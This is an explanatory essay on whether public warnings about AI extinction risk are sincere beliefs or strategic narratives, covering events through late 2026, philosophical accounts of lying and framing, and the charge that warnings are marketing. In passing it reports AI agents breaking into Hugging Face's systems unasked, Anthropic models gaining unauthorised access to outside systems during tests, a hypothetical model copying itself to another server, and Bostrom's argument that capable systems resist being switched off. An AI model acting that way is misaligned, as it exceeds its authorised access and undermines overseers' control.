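# Public warnings about AI risk: strategic narrative or sincere belief

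## Who warns about AI risk, and who calls it a story

Since 2023, many of the researchers and executives who build artificial intelligence have publicly warned that it could cause human extinction. Scientists outside the companies and some campaign groups have issued the same warning. Opponents often respond by challenging the speakers' motives instead of discussing the technology, saying that they promote a story for profit, power or political advantage. In political communication, a story told to influence its audience is called a strategic narrative, whether or not the teller believes it.

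The danger at issue is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. This includes a world in which people survive but AI systems make every important decision and people cannot regain control. It does not include mass unemployment or a ruinous cyberattack from which societies recover.

People in the field compare their fears using p(doom), a person's own rough estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's systems, has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. The two figures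 aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger set a deadline and counted only extinction. There are no past cases from which to calculate either figure, so both are personal judgments, which can be sincere and still badly wrong.

### The camps

Safety advocates are people and groups who publicly warn of severe AI risk and call for measures against it. Opponents often call them "doomers". They have never formed a single body, and the most prominent of them run the companies that build the technology. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, Sam Altman heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk controls a third developer, xAI. All three have asked for more government oversight. When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. The article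 also points out that laboratory staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and so often warn about progress that outsiders cannot observe. That would explain why an honest warning sounds hollow, but it does not help an outsider tell one from a sales pitch.

That suspicion fits the independent scientists less well. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk freely about risk. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have warned from university posts. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, co-wrote a standard textbook on AI.

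Two American non-profit campaign groups, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, organised the best-known public statements of 2023. Much of the money for AI safety work comes from donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to give where their money does the most good. Many of the members rank AI among the gravest threats. The connection has made the movement's name a political insult. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that in September 2026 the White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

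Another group of critics cares most about the harm AI does now. It includes Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on language models, and Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the paper. They point to biased systems, badly paid data work and the concentration of power in a few firms, and they want tighter rules for AI companies. They also think talk of extinction helps those companies.

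Opponents of regulation share this disbelief but want the opposite policy. They include David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds political groups that campaign against AI rules. They usually argue that restraint would give America's lead to China. The camps do not divide by party. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China, called the risks "scary as hell" in September 2026.

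### From a philosopher's book to a one-sentence statement

The idea that AI could be dangerous is older than the AI companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human ability far behind. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the worry its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues, roughly, that a system can be extremely capable and still have almost any goal, because being good at achieving goals doesn't make the goals good. Whatever the goal, he argues, gathering resources and avoiding being switched off will tend to help the system achieve it. If the system is far more capable than people are, they may be unable to correct it once they discover that its goal was wrong. No such system existed when Bostrom wrote, and for some years the argument circulated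 mainly among AI researchers and effective altruists.

ChatGPT brought warnings about AI risk to a mass audience. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. No leading laboratory paused. Musk had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter, and critics have cited the timing ever since.

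Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, none of whom had signed the March letter. People who believed the warnings were sincere could cite the fact that the heads of the three leading laboratories had publicly said their own product might kill everyone. Skeptics could answer that these men had signed only the statement that made no demands, which a company could endorse without changing what it did.

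### September 2026

Over the next three years, warnings kept coming from inside the industry. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril". In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. That month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, quotes their request that the US support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

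On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He was not a senior figure, and had worked at the company for about four months, in the team that handles pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had spent three years in research across OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Coxon particularly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) quotes his prediction that this would lead to "superhuman systems that can hack anything". He told Axios that he left two months before his shares in the company would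 have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

Coxon's resignation post reached a far larger audience than Leike's or Sharma's, although, as Lichtenberg notes, its argument was not new, and more senior people had made it before. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million in its first two days, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days and had reached 173 million by 25 September. Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% and added that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, and the safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". The importance Americans gave to AI jumped in polling over the following week.

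Lichtenberg suggests two reasons why this warning spread when others had not. Public anger over data centres had already turned many people against the AI industry. The posts may also have set off what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because it keeps appearing. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the view count is not evidence that Coxon was right, nor is it evidence of manipulation.

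In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His first reason is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second is the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe, and he worries that one could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

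Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to doing this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He also argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This reasoning is coherent on its own terms, because a delay is more useful when there is something to examine during it, but an opponent could call it convenient,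 since it excuses Anthropic for the years in which it caught up with its rivals. Altman endorsed pacing that weekend and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk also responded favourably.

Trump answered on Monday 14 September in a string of posts on his own network, Truth Social. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", as quoted in ABC News's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. It was his third attack on calls for AI safety rules in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is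 the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). Later that day he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". He made much the same point on 21 September, as Raw Story reported in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026).

His actions in the following weeks were harder to interpret. On 29 September he brought technology executives to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and that Trump called the pact "morally binding". No law enforces it. Amodei signed and told reporters it was only "a start". The same day Trump ordered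 federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal on 2 October, although his government had just taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents.

Trump does not seem to have taken back the word "hoax" by early December 2026. He had settled on the view that AI is immensely powerful, that it will not escape human control, and that the companies can police themselves. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credited the accord with encouraging outside evaluation across the industry. He also asked for legislation, which the accord lacks, including legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

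### Who accuses whom

Someone who calls a danger a hoax claims both that it isn't real and that the people who describe it know it isn't. Few of the other accusers make both claims.

Sacks focuses on the motive behind the warnings. He has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials, and in the week of Coxon's resignation he and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). Basu, who reported the remarks in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), says they also tied the alarm to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. In their view, political operatives and the established laboratories are to blame. Johnston, who sides with the safety advocates, makes the reverse accusation, tracing much of the online backlash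 to accounts linked to the industry and the White House.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication and has long criticised the big technology firms, disagrees with Sacks and thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. He declines to say the same of Altman or Musk. He objects to Amodei's plan, arguing that every step would benefit Anthropic and that evaluators without government force behind them would end up dependent on the company they inspect. His article appeared three days after the posts in which Trump found it absurd that executives would ask for rules that would ruin them. Karpf thinks the rules they are asking for would help them win. The two views conflict only if they concern the same rules, and to some extent they don't. Trump had in mind regulation "strongly implemented", while Karpf was describing a scheme that the industry would largely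 run itself.

Others on the left complain that superintelligence is a fantasy. The commentator Jim Stewartson (2026) traces the idea to the "doomer alternate universe" of Peter Thiel, a conservative technology investor, and says that in 60 years it has been "wrong every time". He was commenting on a speech by Trump at the United Nations, so in his view Trump is repeating the doomers' story, even though Trump calls AI takeover a hoax.

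Safety advocates also make a version of this charge against one another. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He complained that sensational social media accounts dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and he thought a backlash was inevitable. By September he was listing "doomerism" among the accusations people make against Anthropic.

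## The difference between stating a belief and managing a story

Different accusations against safety advocates need different evidence, because not all of them involve lying. A person can mislead without lying, or repeat a claim without caring whether it is true. People can also talk themselves into a belief that suits them, and some are paid to say what they sincerely believe.

### Lying, misleading and not caring

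Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional one, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. By this definition, the head of an AI company is lying if he privately thinks extinction is a fantasy but tells a Senate committee that it is a real danger, hoping the senators will believe him. He would still be lying if AI later proved to be that dangerous, because he only has to believe that the statement is false. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by telling them that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied, although what he said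 was true. A researcher who warns of a catastrophe she sincerely expects has not lied, even if it never comes. How dangerous AI proves to be therefore would not show whether safety advocates were lying.

People can also deceive with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. Suppose a company announces that its new model tried to copy itself to another server during a test, but leaves out that the testers had spent weeks building a situation in which it would. The announcement is accurate, but it leaves the audience with a false idea of how the model behaves in ordinary use. On the traditional definition, neither this nor simply staying silent is a lie, though some philosophers would count both as lies.

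Selection misleads less when the speaker admits to it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, explained why he and the company had until then said little about AI's benefits. He wanted to "maximize leverage" by concentrating on risks, and he thought that companies praising their own technology "can come off like propagandists" (quoted in Barkett, *The Compulsory Imaginary*, 2026). He thus acknowledged choosing what to stress partly for its effect. The amount of alarm in his earlier public statements was therefore a poor guide to how he weighed the dangers against the benefits, though this doesn't show that he doubts the danger.

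In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it serves their purpose, so bullshit "need not be false". A publicist would fit this description if they wrote for a client selling safety software that AI may end humanity, and for a client selling chips that it will cure cancer, without wondering whether either claim was true.

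Frankfurt takes his classic examples of bullshit from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use polling and market research to get every word right. Campaigners who test their messages, as some safety advocates do, can look like another example. But they still care about the truth if they use the tests to choose which of their real beliefs to mention first, rather than to choose what they claim to believe.

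Frankfurt also thinks bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they don't know, which is a problem for p(doom) estimates. A researcher may be sincerely frightened and still be bullshitting when they say "17%", if they have never tried to work out a number and give one only because a podcast host wants it.

Motivated belief is belief that a person holds partly because it is convenient. For example, a researcher who worries about extinction might take a large salary at an AI company and, a few months later, come to think that the safest course is for careful companies, such as his own, to build the technology first. He may be right, and he is honest when he says so, because his interests have changed what he thinks. Similarly, an investor in chips can gradually come to find talk of extinction silly. A critic who accuses someone of motivated belief is no longer accusing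 them of lying, because a motivated belief is still sincerely held.

### Framing and strategic narrative

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as choosing to "select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them stand out, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do about it. Entman's best-known example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% of subjects preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme, just as accurately, as one under which 400 people would die, 22% did. Entman adds that people frame unconsciously as well as on purpose, so finding a frame in a warning is not a sign of bad faith, nor does it settle whether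 the speaker believes the warning.

A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. The one-sentence statement of 2023 gives a problem and a vague remedy, but no cause and no one to blame. Annual reports to American investors do give a cause. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of these reports, found that leading technology firms tended to blame AI's harms to society on misuse by third parties, and rarely on their own part in building the systems. Third parties do misuse AI, so the firms' statements can be accurate and still give a flattering picture of the firms.

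Strategic narrative is a broader idea from the study of foreign policy. *Strategic Narrative* (Miskimmon, O'Loughlin and Roselle, 2018) defines such narratives as a tool that political actors use to influence how others behave, by getting them to accept a common account of how international politics reached its present state and where it is heading. An earlier article by the same scholars, *Strategic narrative* (Roselle, Miskimmon and O'Loughlin, 2014), divides a narrative into actors, a setting, a conflict and a resolution. It also describes the issue narrative, which explains why a policy is needed and how it will succeed.

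Amodei's September essay on pacing is an issue narrative. The actors are the AI companies and the democratic and authoritarian governments, the setting is a sudden acceleration in AI, the conflict is the danger from swarms of agents, and the resolution is the three-step plan. Trump's reply has the same parts, but its conflict is a conspiracy and its resolution is a strong president. Both men told these stories to influence policy, and both may believe them.

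Suspicion of such stories began before the warnings of 2023. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. One described a "story crisis" in which people, especially in the big technology companies, told stories about AI to further their own agendas. The interviewees complained about both threats and promises of miracles. Chubb and colleagues recommend asking who tells a story, in what genre and for what purpose. These are good questions, but answering them all would not establish whether the storyteller was sincere.

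### Sincere and useful at the same time

A speaker may or may not believe a warning, whether or not it helps them, but critics often treat proof that it helps as proof that the speaker doesn't mean it. These invented cases illustrate the possible combinations.

| | The warning helps the speaker | The warning hurts the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes it** | A researcher who fears extinction wins a grant to study it. | An engineer who fears extinction resigns and gives up valuable shares. |
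| **The speaker doesn't believe it** | An executive who thinks the danger is science fiction describes it to investors, to make the product sound powerful. | The same executive gives the same speech to senators, who respond with rules that cost the company a fortune. |

A researcher with a grant to study AI risk can benefit from warning about it and still believe the warning. Cancer doctors earn their living from a disease they sincerely think is dangerous, and nobody takes their salaries as evidence that they made it up. Belief and financial interest also commonly coincide in AI, without anyone plotting it, because people who think a technology will be immensely powerful are the most likely to found companies that build it. When they say what they think, they make their product sound impressive.

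Barkett offers a related explanation after comparing Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* with an essay Altman published a few weeks earlier. Both men make AI's arrival seem inevitable, mention the risks without tempering their optimism, and leave the impression that the companies are indispensable. Barkett attributes the resemblance partly to the two companies' shared position, and writes that the contradictions in Amodei's essay are "not evidence of bad faith". Two essays are a small sample, and rivals may also copy each other. Still, a company's message can serve its interests without anyone having designed it to.

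The executive who misjudges the senators is probably the rarest of the four, since people seldom keep promoting something they don't believe when doing so harms them. A warning that harms the speaker's interests is therefore better evidence of belief than one that serves them.

### Motives, arguments and testimony

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin when that origin has no bearing on its truth. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her donations, people might have admired her courage, but that wouldn't make it right either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* makes the same point about factory owners who commission studies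 showing that their pollution is within legal limits, since the studies may be sound even though they serve the owners' interests.

Such reasoning is common in the debate about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of argument, records one speaker's argument that men whose status depends on being clever feel threatened by a cleverer machine, and that fear of extinction comes from this anxiety. Even if the psychology were right, it wouldn't follow that the machine is safe. Klement points out that we can infer that a belief is false from its origin only if that origin produces false beliefs more often than true ones. Wishful thinking doesn't meet this condition. It is unreliable but sometimes right by luck, so tracing a belief to it removes a reason to accept the belief without giving a reason to accept the opposite.

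Motives matter when people have to take someone's word. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, a reference page on logic, distinguishes an argument, which anybody can check, from testimony, which depends on the witness. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that it is reasonable to consider a claim's origin in such cases. People who can't work out a chess position themselves still trust a move by the computer Deep Blue because they know how it finds its moves.

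Warnings about AI usually contain both argument and testimony. Bostrom's claim that a highly capable system could have almost any goal is an argument, and its merit doesn't depend on who paid for it. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems is testimony because few outsiders can check it, so how far to believe it depends partly on his honesty and his interests. The same applies to reassurance. Huang's interest in selling chips doesn't refute his claim that robots won't take over, but it is a reason not to take his word for it.

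### How much a warning reveals about belief

We can use probability to work out how much weight testimony deserves. *Argument Content and Argument Source*, by Hahn, Harris and Corner, uses the Bayesian approach, in which a person starts with a probability and revises it according to how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. People seem to judge testimony in a similar way. In two experiments by Harris, Hahn and colleagues, people's ratings of how convincing they found an expert-backed claim broadly matched a Bayesian model.

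All the numbers in the following example are invented. Take 1,000 people in a position to warn about AI, half of whom believe in the danger. The other half don't, and care only about profit. A believer issues a warning with probability 0.8. A non-believer does so with probability 0.4, because a warning brings publicity. The 500 believers then produce 400 warnings and the 500 non-believers produce 200. Of the 600 people who warn, 400 mean it, so hearing a warning raises the probability that the speaker is sincere from 50% to 67%:

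(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

Now suppose that warning costs the speaker a fortune. Believers still warn with probability 0.8, but only one non-believer in 20 does. The non-believers' warnings fall from 200 to 25, and the probability that someone who warns is sincere rises to 400 out of 425, or 94%. Economists call an act like this a costly signal, meaning one that is expensive for someone who doesn't hold the belief it expresses.

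The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 2 when warning requires little sacrifice and 16 when it requires a great one. A great sacrifice will also deter some believers from speaking. If their probability of warning fell to 0.2, the ratio would be 4 and the probability that the speaker is sincere would be 80%. A skeptic who initially thinks only one speaker in ten is sincere would reach 18% after a warning that required little sacrifice and 64% after one that required a great sacrifice. Two reasonable people can therefore see the same resignation and disagree about whether the person was sincere, although both should become less suspicious.

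The 94% is the probability that the speaker believes the warning, not that the warning is true. People have given up fortunes for beliefs that were plainly false. To estimate whether the warning is true, a listener also needs to know how often sincere people with similar expertise are right about similar questions, and no such record exists.

### Observations that could tell believers from storytellers

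Statements people made before they had anything to gain are useful evidence of sincerity. Someone who warned about AI as a student, with no company to promote or grant to renew, can't have been motivated by either. If that person later founded an AI company, the belief may have led to the commercial interest rather than the reverse. But an old statement doesn't prove that the person still believes it.

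Private statements help show whether a belief is sincere, because a person who is only performing it has little reason to do so for close colleagues. Lawsuits have made some AI founders' early emails public. But private talk isn't always candid. In an office where everyone worries about extinction, a new employee may claim to share the worry to fit in, and an executive who expects to be sued may write emails with a judge in mind.

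What people give up is evidence of sincerity, for the reason the arithmetic illustrates, if the loss is real and nothing makes up for it. Coxon left before his shares vested, which appears to have cost him a lot of money. A skeptic should subtract whatever an audience of more than 100 million was worth to him, but that depends on what he wanted, which outsiders can't easily observe.

A final test is whether the message changes when the incentives do. Miskimmon and colleagues warn governments about a "say-do" gap between words and conduct, and a company that calls its product a possible threat to humanity while cutting its safety staff would have one. Differences between audiences can be just as revealing, for instance if a company warned Congress about extinction but spoke to its investors only about competition.

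Comparing companies is of limited help in telling sincere warnings from strategic ones. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of public statements by the world's 1,000 largest companies, estimates that 62% of them acknowledge no AI risks, and finds that the information sector acknowledges the most. That could be because technology companies gain most from making AI sound powerful, or because they know most about it. It is better to compare what one speaker says before and after their incentives change, while the evidence about AI stays the same. Such cases are scarce because the evidence usually changes quickly.

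Motivated believers are the hardest to detect because they say the same things in private as in public, and they may make real sacrifices. Only their earlier statements, or a suspicious match between their opinions and interests over many years, could reveal them.

### From one suspicion to several charges

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the ways talk of existential risk benefits technology companies: it makes their products seem powerful and sophisticated, helps them recruit by making the work sound important, and encourages investment. The charge that the warnings are marketing is based on these benefits.

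Other items on the list concern regulation. Executives who present themselves as the only people able to manage the danger gain influence over the rules, and burdensome rules can hold back smaller competitors. The companies can also appear to welcome regulation while escaping it for products that pose no existential risk. This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Bristow and colleagues add that attention to distant dangers lets companies avoid questions about copyright and surveillance, which is part of the charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms. Media companies benefit too, because frightening stories attract readers and people tend to think pessimists are clever. The list omits the accusation that the alarm is a paid campaign, because that accusation concerns donors and political operatives more than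 the companies' own profits.

A list of possible benefits doesn't show that warnings produced any of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler account of the investment boom, in which ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush of development then caused the worry. It also argues that technology executives are prominent in policy debates because they were already rich and powerful.

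Even proof that a warning brought a benefit would not show that the speaker was insincere. A critic would also have to show that the speaker issued the warning for the sake of that benefit and didn't believe it. Bristow and colleagues don't go that far. They say that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to. They also report that some critics would be satisfied if safety advocates admitted that their warnings help the companies "regardless of the validity of that concern", which a sincere person could admit without retracting the warning.

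The charges can also conflict. A company that warns of extinction to attract customers needs to impress people without frightening them so much that they demand a halt. If it wants to burden its rivals with regulation, it needs people to be frightened enough for laws to pass, and those laws may be expensive for the company as well.

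## The charge that warnings are marketing

An AI company that describes its technology as able to end civilisation is also describing it as extraordinarily powerful, and power is what AI companies have to sell. Critics who regard the warnings as advertising start from this observation. Their argument runs:

1. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is immensely powerful.
2. A reputation for immense power brings a company customers and investors, and so raises its value.
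3. The companies know this.
4. Therefore they issue the warnings in order to win customers and investors.

A person can accept the first three statements and still reject the fourth. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, came close to that position in Undark in 2023 when he discussed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were "genuinely concerned", but he suspected that market forces had also played a part. His remark that "Doomsaying is great marketing" is mainly a claim about the effect of a warning.

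Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that industry leaders actively cultivate public alarm. They say this alarm works as "sophisticated marketing hype" because a company that says its product could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power". Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no data on whether any warning raised sales or investment.

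### From criti-hype to *The AI Con*

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, summarises it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" of the technology it attacks. Vinsel's complaint was about critics who believe a company's boasts and add only that the results will be terrible. Such critics give the company free publicity, even if they dislike it.

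The same paper gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. He assumed that the software works. The paper calls such fears "wishful worries" and contrasts them with the harm the software already does, for instance when employers use it in hiring.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, aim the complaint at the industry itself. The book opens at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their p(doom) and got answers from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such figures are fantasies in mathematical notation that win headlines and make the people in the room feel important. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender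 called doomerism "another kind of AI hype". She thinks "doomers" and "boosters" agree that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how it will turn out.

Hanna added that hype sells AI because managers fear being left behind by competitors who have it. For this argument to work, talk of extinction only has to make AI seem too powerful to ignore. Buyers don't have to fear extinction themselves. Calo had drawn the same connection in 2023.

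Others have since extended the charge to people who don't sell AI. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (2026), Scherer complains that even Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding opponent of Silicon Valley, has adopted the industry's story by repeating warnings about superintelligence, though Scherer doesn't accuse him of bad faith. Luccioni and LaCroix think protesters can also amplify the hype they oppose when they treat AI as a single autonomous threat.

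Criti-hype depends on inflated claims, so a critic who accurately describes a technology's power isn't engaging in it. In 2023 Calo saw "no obvious path" from the models of the day to an AI able to escape every attempt to contain it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The incidents don't make extinction likely, but they make it harder to dismiss warnings about AI's power as unfounded sales talk. The warnings could still be marketing, since accurate claims can also help sell a product.

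### Too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version, saying people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger and larger versions, ending with the full one that November. Daily AI Bites' *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* treats the episode as the precedent for later decisions to withhold a model. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so it could not have been trying to increase sales. Any benefit would have come from attracting investors and recruits and improving its reputation.

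On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company judged it too dangerous to release to the public. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic gave about 50 industry partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had similar tools. Tech Brew's *Mythos continues to mystify* (2026) explained that the model could find software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, combine several of them into a new attack and write the code to carry it out. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

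Later that month, Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the announcement was "clearly incredible marketing", and compared it to telling people you are about to drop a bomb on them and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) also reports his promise that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases, so he was promoting his own company at the time. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes Brian Phillips in The Ringer, who called the withholding of a dangerous model "a move the industry has pulled before".

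Experts disagreed about the model. Lusthaus (2026) describes skeptics who thought the news was a "nothingburger", while finance ministers and central bankers told the BBC they were seriously concerned. He adds that the restricted release increased the mystique. This supports the claim that the warnings worked as marketing, but it is weaker evidence that they were intended as marketing, because a company that sincerely thought a hacking tool was dangerous would also restrict it. Bluffing would also have been risky, since dozens of outside organisations had the model and could have said it was disappointing.

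Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that news of Mythos got out about two weeks early, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post. The leak doesn't show what the company privately believed, because companies write blog posts for the public.

Neither case involved a warning of extinction. OpenAI was worried about spam and Anthropic about cyberattacks. The two releases show that companies attract attention when they call a model dangerous, but they don't show whether warning that AI could kill everyone has the same effect.

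### Why Ford doesn't do it

The obvious objection to the charge, which Phillips raises himself, is that other industries don't advertise this way. He notes that Ford's chief executive doesn't launch a new pickup by frightening people about it. If fear were good marketing, car makers would presumably use it too. The reply, from Naureckas's headline, is that a company able to destroy the world could do wonders for your hedge fund.

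The rejoinder works because trucks and AI differ. A truck that catches fire is a worse truck, and the fault has nothing to do with why people buy it. In a model like Mythos, the same ability is both useful and dangerous. A bank's security team and a thief would both want such a tool because it finds hidden flaws.

Extinction warnings fit this pattern less well because they combine two claims. The first, that AI will be enormously capable, would appeal to a hedge fund. The second, that its makers may be unable to control it, would give the fund a reason not to trust it with money. A company interested only in promotion could make the first claim without the second. Huang does roughly this when he promotes Nvidia's chips as the basis of a technological revolution and dismisses the idea that robots will take over.

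### Whether fear raises money

Anthropic's finances are the best-documented test of this charge, though a crude one. In late May 2026, seven weeks after the Mythos announcement, the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, overtaking OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In September, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, Coxon resigned, Hubinger gave his estimate of the odds of extinction, and Amodei called for a slower pace.

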